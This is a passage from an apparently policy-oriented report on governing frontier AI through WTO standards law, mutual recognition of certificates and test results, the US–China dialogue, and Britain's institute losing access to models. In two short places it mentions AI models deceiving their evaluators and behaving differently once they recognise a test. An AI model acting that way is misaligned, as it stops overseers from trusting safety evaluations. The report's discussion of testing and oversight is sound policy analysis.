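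These are good reasons to be careful about Guzman's proposal in general, but they are less convincing for frontier AI, where the main holdouts are the two strongest countries. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying that safeguards need international cooperation because AI's risks cross borders. Singapore never consented to those risks, and it is as sovereign as the United States. Sovereign equality therefore supports its complaint about exposure to American models at least as well as it supports the American refusal, though it doesn't give Singapore the right to choose who tests those models.

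### Peru's sardines

Trade law offers a partial way round the problem. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article 2.4, a member that makes compulsory rules for products must use relevant international standards as a basis for them, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. By consenting to the agreement, members accepted in advance that standards not yet written, including ones they might later oppose, would have legal consequences for them.

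*EC–Sardines* (2002) concerned a European Union regulation that allowed shops to sell tinned fish as "preserved sardines" only if it was *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, allowed sellers to call the Pacific fish sardines if they added a qualifying name, such as the country it came from.

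The Europeans argued that a standard counted only if the body had adopted it by consensus. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, disagreed, for two reasons:

- An explanatory note says that the agreement also covers documents "that are not based on consensus".
- The drafters had borrowed their definition of a standard from an ISO/IEC guide that required consensus, and had left that requirement out.

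The European rule contradicted the Codex standard, so Europe had not used the standard as a basis for it. Europe could still have won if the standard had been unsuitable for protecting consumers from confusion. The Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the standard was suitable, and Peru did so by showing that qualified names would not mislead shoppers. Europe changed its regulation in 2003.

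A standard can count in a later trade dispute even if a government voted against it. A delegate who votes on a technical text may think it is voluntary and find years later that it restricts what their government can regulate.

But Article 2.4 applies only to a government that has decided to regulate. If the United States sets no compulsory test for AI models, it has no obligation under this article, however many international testing standards appear. If the EU created its own test for AI in toys when an international one existed, however, it could have to defend the difference.

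The holdout's refusal matters less abroad. Suppose the EU copied a testing standard that the American delegation had voted against. The agreement presumes that a safety rule which follows an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, so the United States would struggle to challenge it on that ground. American exporters would then have to meet the standard in Europe even though their government had rejected it. (Deliberate trade pressure on holdouts is a separate subject.)

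### What makes a standards body international

If any group could call its text an international standard, Article 2.4 would give a few governments or companies power over everyone else. The Appellate Body dealt with this problem in *US–Tuna II* (2012). The United States did not allow a "dolphin-safe" label on tuna from boats that deliberately surrounded dolphins with nets. Mexican boats often fished this way under a regional agreement, which defined tuna as "dolphin-safe" if no dolphins were killed or seriously injured in catching it. Mexico argued that this definition was the relevant international standard.

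The Appellate Body ruled that it was not, because the regional organisation did not meet the requirement that membership be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A country could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico argued that the invitation was a formality but did not persuade the judges. They held that a body must be open without discrimination at every stage of writing a standard, not only at one particular moment.

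A body must also have "recognised" activities in standardisation. The Appellate Body looked at both facts and norms to decide what this means. It is relevant how many countries help to write the standards and treat them as valid. It is also relevant whether the body follows six principles that the WTO's committee on technical barriers adopted in 2000:

- Transparency: outsiders can see proposals and drafts in time to comment on them.
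- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process doesn't favour a particular supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile opposing views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards answer real regulatory or market needs and keep up with science.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting other international standards.
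- The development dimension: poorer countries get help to participate in practice.

A standards body does not have to meet all of these principles, but the Appellate Body said that following them makes recognition easier to establish. A standards body should therefore try to reach consensus, but under *EC–Sardines* a standard can count even if the attempt fails.

The case also shows that a label can be compulsory in law without being compulsory in the shops. American sellers could lawfully sell tuna with no label at all, but the Appellate Body still treated the labelling conditions as a compulsory rule, because no seller could make a dolphin-safe claim in any other way. If a government reserved the words "safety-tested AI" for products that passed its own test, it might find that Article 2.4 applied to that test too. (The United States eventually won the dispute over its label in 2018, after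 changing the rules.)

### ISO, SAFA and the safety institutes

ISO and IEC write their AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, which meets the test fairly comfortably. National standards bodies from around 40 countries, including the United States and China, are voting members, and others can join. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee could therefore adopt a standard over American or Chinese opposition, and under *EC–Sardines* that opposition would not disqualify the standard.

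It is weaker on participation. A country may have the right to send experts but be unable to afford it, a problem the sixth principle covers. Also, Article 2.4 concerns standards for products and their related processes, and the committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, fits poorly because it covers management. An ISO/IEC method for testing whether a model helps people make pathogens would fit better.

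SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would probably fail this test, because it would be hard to argue that a process controlled by three American companies favours no particular supplier. Admitting foreign companies would help, but the agreement's criterion is openness to the relevant bodies of WTO members, which most naturally means national standards bodies.

SAFA could get round this by passing its text to ISO and IEC, which let approved outside organisations submit a finished specification for national bodies to vote on. If ISO and IEC adopted SAFA's tests, the tests would gain the standing that SAFA lacks. Cohere or the Chinese government could also try to change or defeat the tests through the national bodies, which they could not do while three competitors controlled the text.

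Ten founding members, counting the EU as one, set up an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. China was not among them. If newcomers need the existing members' agreement to join, the network resembles the dolphin agreement in *US–Tuna II*, and its methods would not count as international standards even if they were the best available. The institutes' need for secrecy may be a good reason to restrict membership, but the network would still not meet the WTO's openness requirement.

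Security and openness conflict here. A secret test of a model's ability to design weapons might measure the danger well but would make a poor international standard. The solution, as with a test that a law makes compulsory, would be to keep only the questions secret and submit the rest of the test to ISO.

### Whether the rules cover a model on the internet

All of this assumes that an AI model is a good, because the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers only goods. The agreement clearly applies to toys, cars and medical devices that contain AI. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, which suggests that it thought the agreement covered at least some of the act. But someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT through a website receives no goods in the ordinary sense and seems to be buying a service. Downloaded model weights are harder to classify,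 because WTO members have never settled whether software sent over the internet is a good, a service or something else.

A separate WTO agreement covers services, including those that companies deliver online, and it places much weaker obligations on governments that decline a standard. It has no equivalent of Article 2.4. When a panel judges whether certain technical standards for services are too burdensome, it must take account of international standards "applied by that Member". A government that has declined a standard doesn't apply it, so whether the standard counts again depends on the government's consent. This provision also covers only the sectors in which the government has made commitments to open its market.

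Article 2.4 could apply to a robot controlled by a frontier model but not to the same model on a website. These rules are therefore weakest at covering the products that most worry safety testers.

Enforcement has weakened too. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the appeal, which leaves the first ruling without legal effect. The EU, China and some other members have joined a substitute appeal system, but the United States has not. A government can also invoke national security. The trade rules give regulators a reason to prefer international standards, but they do little to constrain a powerful state determined to ignore them.

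### What governments have refused to sign

Most of the documents that governments have refused to sign would not have bound them anyway. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. These objections were nearly opposite, and a text that demanded more on security might have satisfied Britain.

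A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain, China and more than 80 other signatories endorsed the AI Impact Summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary cooperation. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration gave no international body any power.

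The September 2026 statement asked for more. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) gives its title as "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" and names the presidents and prime ministers who launched it, Alexander Stubb of Finland and Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission. They want three things:

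- Developers should have to test models before release, and outside experts should have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

The statement is not binding, even on its signatories. Hindustan Times points out that it creates no agency or testing regime and sets no thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate these. The leaders who signed may find it awkward to oppose testing at home, but they have not promised to accept any particular body's verdict.

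The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, but they do not form a single group of holdouts. France used its presidency of the Security Council that same week to put frontier AI on the agenda. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The statement also remained open for more countries to endorse.

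The American refusal is the clearest. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" and said the United States would not permit rules that destroyed the technology's potential, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.) He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching, which leaves room for American oversight and for agreements with governments that the United States chooses.

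That month the United States and nine partners signed such an agreement, a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Australia and Singapore among the partners, and both had also signed the September statement. They evidently see no contradiction between an American-led group and a UN institution. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

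Beijing's wider concern is falling behind. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A slowdown that froze countries' current positions would favour the leading country. China would therefore want to know whether a proposed testing rule was a safety measure or a way to protect the American lead, though it could be both.

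China accepts state control of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says that companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass security assessments before launch, and that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. A newer, nonbinding Chinese framework identifies the risk of models deceiving their evaluators and recommends that developers check safety during training. Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a developer. China accepts a duty to test under its own officials, so its dispute with a foreign or private evaluator would be about who does the testing and how much they may see.

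### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have been more willing to deal with each other than with a world body. They discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. The two governments confirmed this after President Xi's state visit later that week and agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence".

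By mid-November the incident channel was still not working. Bessent said the two sides would use that month's talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Shared testing methods would have been the part of the dialogue closest to certification.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. In AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention an agreement on testing. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said that the countries should communicate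 more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that the next formal round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November.

VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding, but that alone would not keep it from being binding. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974) the International Court of Justice held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Those statements were clear, and the court found that France had meant to commit itself. The Shenzhen understanding, by contrast, is known mainly from an interview with one side's Treasury secretary. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have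 to decide what counts as a "major" operation. A lawyer would have trouble showing that either country had accepted a legal duty, or what that duty was.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require both governments to have rules making their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. Lim and Kok recall a discouraging precedent from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, because the channel requires only that the two countries recognise they share some vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other first.

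Sharing test methods might be easier than agreeing on limits. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings Institution discussion in October at which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to restrain itself. One of Sheehan's examples was how to test a system that behaves differently once it recognises the test. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought arms control was the wrong model at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. Lewis saw standards, principles and guidelines as more realistic.

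The exchange is also risky, because the other side could learn from a good test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks something about how to build one that can, and a government that knows the questions can prepare its models to pass. Washington and Beijing would probably have to start by sharing methods and withhold the most sensitive tests. If both came to use the same method, neither would have to recognize the other's authority, just as France did not have to recognize Britain's when it adopted Greenwich time.

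## Mutual recognition of certificates and test results

Under mutual recognition, two jurisdictions or bodies agree to accept each other's certificates, test results or rules, so a product that has passed in one doesn't have to pass again in the other. Even if the United States and China shared their test methods, each would still run every test itself, and mutual recognition would save some of that work. A developer that refuses a British evaluator because an American one has already done the same tests is in effect asking for mutual recognition. Britain has a reason to agree only if it trusts the American evaluator and can see the results.

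### What one country can accept from another

A government can recognise four different things, and each requires a different amount of trust:

- Test results. A foreign laboratory takes the measurements, and the importing country's officials decide what they mean. The officials have to trust the laboratory's competence and honesty.
- Certificates. A foreign certifier checks the product against the importing country's rules and also gives the verdict. The importing country has to trust its judgement in borderline cases.
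- Accreditors. The importing country accepts a foreign accreditor's decisions about which certifiers are competent. It then relies on firms it has never examined, including some that don't exist yet.
- Rules. The product gets in because it meets the exporting country's rules, even where these differ from the importer's. The importing country has to trust foreign legislators to decide how much danger is acceptable.

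A government gives up little when it accepts only test results. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's laboratory data on chemical safety, provided that the laboratory followed agreed methods and good practice. This spares companies from repeating the same animal tests. But one government can still ban a chemical that another allows, even when both rely on the same study.

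Accepting another country's rules is much harder. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany generally had to admit drinks lawfully sold in France. Germany had kept out a French blackcurrant liqueur because German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol. France and Germany shared a court and a common market, but no group of states that includes the United States and China has both.

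The approach used for chemicals seems more realistic for AI. Britain could accept an American institute's measurements of a model's hacking ability and still decide for itself whether the model was too dangerous.

### A certificate from San Francisco to Frankfurt

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants to use Claude and asks Anthropic for evidence that it manages AI risks properly. Anthropic sends its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Schellman issued under ANAB's accreditation. The bank knows neither firm, but it can proceed as follows:

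1. It checks its purchasing rules. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators on the Australian accreditor's website, recommends a clause that accepts certificates if the certifier's accreditor has signed the global recognition arrangement.
2. It finds ANAB's name on the certificate and checks that ANAB has signed.
3. It relies on the peer evaluation behind that signature, in which accreditors from other countries examine how a fellow accreditor works.
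4. It checks that the arrangement covers the relevant standard.
5. If so, it accepts the certificate without investigating Schellman.

The first step matters most, because an accreditor's signature doesn't oblige a buyer to do anything. DAkkS (2026), Germany's accreditor, states that mutual recognition can come only from a law that refers to the arrangement or from a contract that does so in a voluntary scheme. The slogan in European co-operation for Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!", therefore promises too much. (The organisation, known as EA, is the association of accreditors in Europe and some neighbouring countries.)

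Until 2026, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) handled laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) handled certifiers. ILAC had 103 full members in October 2025. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) announced that Global ACI, a single body registered in New Zealand, had replaced both on 1 January. Existing accreditations remain valid, and accreditors can use the old logos until about 2029.

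The fourth step may cause trouble for AI certificates. IAF divided its arrangement into levels, from general activities such as certifying management systems down to particular standards, and accreditors add those one at a time. In April 2026, for example, the European group gained recognition for a food-safety standard for cash-and-carry wholesalers, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026).

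deGRANDSON's *The new Global ACI Accreditation is not available for all ISO Standards*, a training company's guide, lists nine management standards that the arrangement covered in April 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. This is a vendor's list and not an official register, and the accreditors may have added to it since. If it is right, ANAB's signature is good evidence that ANAB can judge certifiers of management systems in general, but other signatories have promised nothing about AI certificates in particular.

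That might partly explain why BSI obtained American, British and Dutch accreditation for the same AI standard. One accreditation would have been enough if every buyer accepted it, though BSI may also have wanted logos that local customers know.

In November 2025, European accreditors made ISO/IEC 42006 compulsory for assessing bodies that certify AI management systems, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *Resolutions of the 59th EA General Assembly* (2025). A common standard usually comes before mutual recognition, because it gives peer evaluators a basis for checking each accreditor's work.

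### Accreditors who held out

In September 2025, 41 members of the European association demanded changes to the founding documents of the merged organisation, GLOBAC. DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* reports that the members, who included the British, Swiss, Turkish and Israeli accreditors, said they would decide whether to withdraw if GLOBAC did not meet their demands.

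European co-operation for Accreditation's *Result of the EA extraordinary General Assembly* (2025) records European accreditors' two main objections to the original text. They wanted to delete a power to "engage in trade", and they didn't want to follow any requirement that conflicted with national or regional law. EU law treats accreditation as a public task and forbids accreditors to compete with one another, so some of them could hardly have agreed to the text as it stood. The association still voted to apply for membership.

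By May 2026 the new body's chair was urging the Europeans to accept a revised constitution that gave national law precedence and ruled out market competition. Germany attended that spring's meetings only as an observer, and its economics ministry had the final decision on joining. The European accreditors' threat to leave carried weight because a global arrangement without most of Europe would have been worth much less to everyone else. They also objected to specific clauses, which the other side could rewrite.

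### Article 39

A German regulator enforcing the AI Act would not treat Anthropic's certificate as proof of compliance. Where the Act requires a third party to assess a high-risk system, the assessor must normally be a *notified body*, which an EU country has designated for the task. Article 39 makes an exception for foreign assessors. An American firm that wanted to assess facial recognition software would go through these steps:

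1. The EU and the United States conclude an agreement that covers such assessments.
2. The firm shows that it meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, which include independence, competence and liability insurance, or that it offers an equivalent level of compliance.
3. It receives authorisation to do a notified body's work.
4. It assesses the software against the European requirements.
5. The developer can then sell the software in Europe without a second assessment.

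In this case Europe would recognise an American certificate but not American rules, so software that met every American requirement would still fail certification if it did not meet a European one.

Mutual recognition starts with an agreement between governments. The EU has such agreements with countries including Japan and Australia, but they cover specific product sectors and predate the AI Act. Under the Act's preamble, the European Commission should pursue new ones. If the US government refuses to negotiate, an American assessor cannot gain recognition through competence alone, but it can set up a European subsidiary and apply through that, as American testing firms already do for other products. An American developer can avoid the problem more easily by hiring a European assessor.

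Article 39 of the EU AI Act has little effect on frontier models because it concerns assessors of high-risk systems, whereas the Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office may read a report by Britain's AISI or the US Commerce Department's testing centre, but the Act doesn't require it to accept either in place of its own evaluation.

### The 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU

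The United States and the EU tried mutual recognition in an agreement they signed in May 1998, which covered six sectors and took effect that December. Under the agreement, bodies on each side would test or inspect products against the other side's rules.

| Sector | Result |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | Worked |
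| Recreational boats | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Never worked |
| Medical devices | Never got beyond preparation |
| Inspection of medicine factories | Failed at first, then worked after a new agreement in 2017 |

Mutual recognition succeeded where regulators already left much of the checking to others. The American telecommunications regulator was about to let private firms certify equipment on its behalf, so accepting European certifiers added to a system it had chosen anyway.

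A different agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, was responsible for electrical safety in American workplaces. It insisted on assessing European laboratories by its own procedure, which defeated most of the agreement's purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether European medicine inspectors were as good as its own and didn't finish in time.

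The agencies had a reasonable worry, though their caution could be called protectionism. Trade officials wanted lower costs for exporters, while the FDA would take the blame if a badly run factory in Europe poisoned American patients. The FDA therefore had reason to want to see the foreign inspectors at work.

The medicines part recovered in roughly this way. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to rely on capable foreign inspectors. From 2014 FDA staff observed European countries auditing one another's inspectorates. The two sides signed a new agreement in 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised all 28 countries then in the EU. Each side now relies on the other's factory inspections but still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

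If diplomats negotiated a deal on AI testing without the testers, they would risk repeating the failures of 1998. American and British evaluators would probably do better to sit in on each other's tests before asking for formal recognition.

### Countries that issue and countries that only accept

Computer security has an arrangement that more closely resembles what small countries might need for AI. Governments and companies buy firewalls, smart cards and operating systems that laboratories have tested against the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Members of a recognition arrangement that began in 1998 accept one another's certificates.

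About 30 countries now belong. Somewhat more than half of them issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. A country that wants to start issuing must first let experts from existing issuers watch it handle an evaluation. A country that only accepts certificates needs no laboratories of its own. Issuing is the expensive role, and a country can give it up without leaving. Britain used to issue certificates and now only accepts them.

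The members have also limited what they recognise. The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance, and the laboratory examines the product in more depth at higher levels. The original arrangement covered the first four levels. Since a revision in 2014, members generally recognise only the first two, unless the laboratory used a detailed set of requirements that the members had jointly developed for that type of product. The deeper evaluations had depended more on each laboratory's judgement, which made their results harder to compare. Several European countries kept a separate agreement for higher levels.

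Testing a frontier model takes a great deal of judgement, because an evaluator has to decide how hard to push the model, which tools to give it and how to interpret its hesitation. Following the example of the Common Criteria, governments could start by recognising narrow tests with an agreed method, such as a fixed set of hacking exercises, and leave broad verdicts about a model's alignment until much later.

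The split between issuers and accepters would help with AI because few governments have the staff or the access to test an unreleased model. A country like Kenya could benefit from a British or Japanese result without building an institute of the same size, but it would depend on a few issuers, all with their own interests. The Common Criteria reduce this problem by publishing the requirements, so a government that only accepts certificates can still read what the laboratory had to check, whereas AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential.

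### Cars and self-certification

The United States has maintained vehicle safety while staying out of the main international agreement on approving vehicles. Under this 1958 United Nations agreement, a government tests a type of headlight or brake against a shared regulation and approves it. Other members that apply the same regulation must accept the approval. The agreement began in Europe and now has more than 60 parties, including Japan and the EU.

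In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. The federal regulator then buys some of the cars, tests them and can order a recall. Joining the 1958 agreement would mean accepting approvals, which the American system does not use.

An American carmaker still needs European approval to sell in Europe, and a European one must certify its cars to American standards to sell in the United States. The differences can be small but costly. For example, the UN rules require amber rear indicators, while the American rules also allow red. Under a second agreement, from 1998, the United States helps write common technical regulations but has no duty to accept foreign approvals. In August 2025 the United States and the European Union said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. European safety campaigners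 objected that American rules do less to protect pedestrians.

A government that refuses outside certification of AI could cite this history to defend self-certification with serious checks afterwards. That would be a real safety policy if a regulator tested products and punished false claims. It is less suitable for dangers that appear before release or that nobody can undo. The American regulator can buy a car to test without asking the manufacturer, but an unreleased model is not for sale, and a developer cannot recall model weights that people have already copied.

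### The joint tests of the safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has done some of the groundwork for mutual recognition. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. A second exercise tested two models in ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks and their tendency to leak sensitive information.

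Laboratories in other fields do something similar when they measure the same sample and compare results. If the results differ, they look for the cause before anyone relies on the measurements. The exercises were therefore useful even where the institutes disagreed, but they did not commit any government to accepting a result. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes its work, which does not extend to certification.

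No government is known to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. The American and British AI safety institutes came closest in late 2024, when they tested an Anthropic model and then an OpenAI model together before release. Each institute ran its own tests and they published joint reports, so neither institute's evaluation replaced the other's.

American policy has since moved away from even this. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview in which the US government sees certain models before any other "trusted partner", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. That month, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether the Commerce Department's testing centre could keep publishing its findings, although it would continue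 to test. If the centre did not share them abroad either, other governments could not recognise them.

### Chinese certifiers

China already takes part in the accreditation system. Its national accreditor, CNAS, signed both of the older international arrangements, and China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. A Chinese developer can get a management certificate from a Chinese certifier, and a foreign buyer has, in principle, as much reason to trust CNAS's accreditation as ANAB's.

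State officials control the security assessments that China can require before a generative AI service opens to the public, so a foreign evaluator could replace those officials only if Beijing agreed. China has made such agreements for ordinary goods. A 2008 deal with New Zealand, for instance, lets approved bodies there certify electrical products for China's compulsory safety mark.

Foreign governments may reject Chinese test results even if the laboratories are competent. Laboratories in China test most of the electronics sold in the United States, but in May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to stop recognising laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries, and it began removing Chinese ones that September. The commission did not have to show that a laboratory had measured anything wrongly, because its concern was who controlled it. American and Chinese officials would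 surely have the same concern about each other's frontier-model evaluators.

### Britain's access to American models

AISI is a hard case because it has what most evaluators lack. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Yet it lost early access to some of the most important ones in 2026, in a sequence of events that began with a wider American restriction:

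- The export-control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US government lifted it less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).
- On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. AISI had not tested it, the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, as IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports from the *Financial Times*.
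- Later that month a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* carries the story.
- On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed the decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the restored access the next day.

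Sources disagree about who refused AISI in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) blames a White House order for the exclusion of Mythos 5.1 too. But IT Pro found no confirmed reason for that exclusion at the time, and Bloomberg described a request, not an order.

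A company can legally decline a request, but Anthropic had spent part of June under the export-control order, so refusing this one would have been risky. If Anthropic held the model back to satisfy the US government, its reason for holding out differs from that of a developer that objects to British testing.

AISI had no legal right to the model in either case. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces an answer in which Narayan told Parliament that the institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. By then it had tested more than 30 models. This record may create an expectation of access, but it is much weaker than a promise, and a developer can end the collaboration without breaking any law.

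The *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations received Mythos 5.1, so the episode also does not show that Anthropic avoided testing. If those organisations tested it well, Anthropic may have met its duty to look for dangers before release. But Britain lost the chance to assess those dangers itself, and AISI had good reason to want to examine the next version after the July incident with Mythos 5.

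The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 at about the time AISI went without access to Mythos 5.1. Testing the older version was no substitute, because results for one version can suggest what to look for in the next but don't establish how it will behave. Any recognition agreement for AI would have to specify which version of a model a result covers, and when a change is large enough to need a new test.

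Britain could have managed with less access if it could have relied on American results. To do so, it would have needed to see the results, know how the testers got them, and have some reason to trust the testers on a question where the US government and leading American companies had a great deal at stake. The two countries have no agreement that provides all of this.

The American government's stated reason was that it wanted models to be secure before companies shared them with partners. A narrower agreement could address that concern. American officials could inspect how AISI stores and handles unreleased models and, if satisfied, approve the institute instead of reviewing each model it requests. Accreditors work in much the same way, as did the FDA after it had observed European inspectors. Washington might still refuse if it wants to see every model first.

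Narayan attributed the breakthrough to a recent summit with King Charles, while the *Telegraph* credited the minister's own lobbying. Either way, Britain regained its access through persuasion. Narayan told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

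## Pressure on those who decline through buyers and market access

Britain regained its access to American models by persuasion, because no law entitled it to test them. A government can also bargain with permission to sell, which developers want. Under *conditional access*, nobody has a duty to get certified, but a company or country without the certificate can't enter a market, a port or a contract. Certification therefore becomes a practical necessity, but only for those who need the access they would lose.

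Italy did something similar in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding age checks and clearer privacy notices. European privacy law backed the conditions, and they required little of OpenAI, but Italy, a medium-sized market, still obtained changes from a developer based in San Francisco.

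### Certificates for countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out the fullest proposal for using conditional access on AI. They would certify countries and not companies, in five steps:

1. States found an International AI Organization, which writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and enforces them against the companies on its territory.
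3. The organisation audits the state. It checks the law and also whether the regulator is capable of enforcing it.
4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
5. They may also refuse to sell uncertified states the specialised chips that AI developers need.

Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration examines whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's regulator doesn't.

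Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries rather than developers mainly to protect secrets. International inspectors inside a frontier developer might learn how it trains its models and tell a rival government. If the developer's own government inspects it, less information leaves the country. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies. But a government may be lenient with a developer it regards as a national champion, and auditors who see only the regulator's work might struggle to detect this.

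The proposal's example standard would require licences for companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually hurts the punisher too, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues' most original proposal addresses this by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from uncertified states would lose its own certificate, and enforcement would continue unless members agreed to stop it. They admit that this could also make the scheme collapse. If a very large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading with it in AI or give up the rule, and several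 might leave as well.

They cite a 2022 review of research on treaties, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, as evidence that agreements enforced through trade and finance work best. The review supports this less directly than they suggest. It found that treaties *about* trade and finance usually had their intended effects and that most others did not. It also found that enforcement provisions might improve the others, which is encouraging but weaker evidence for their claim.

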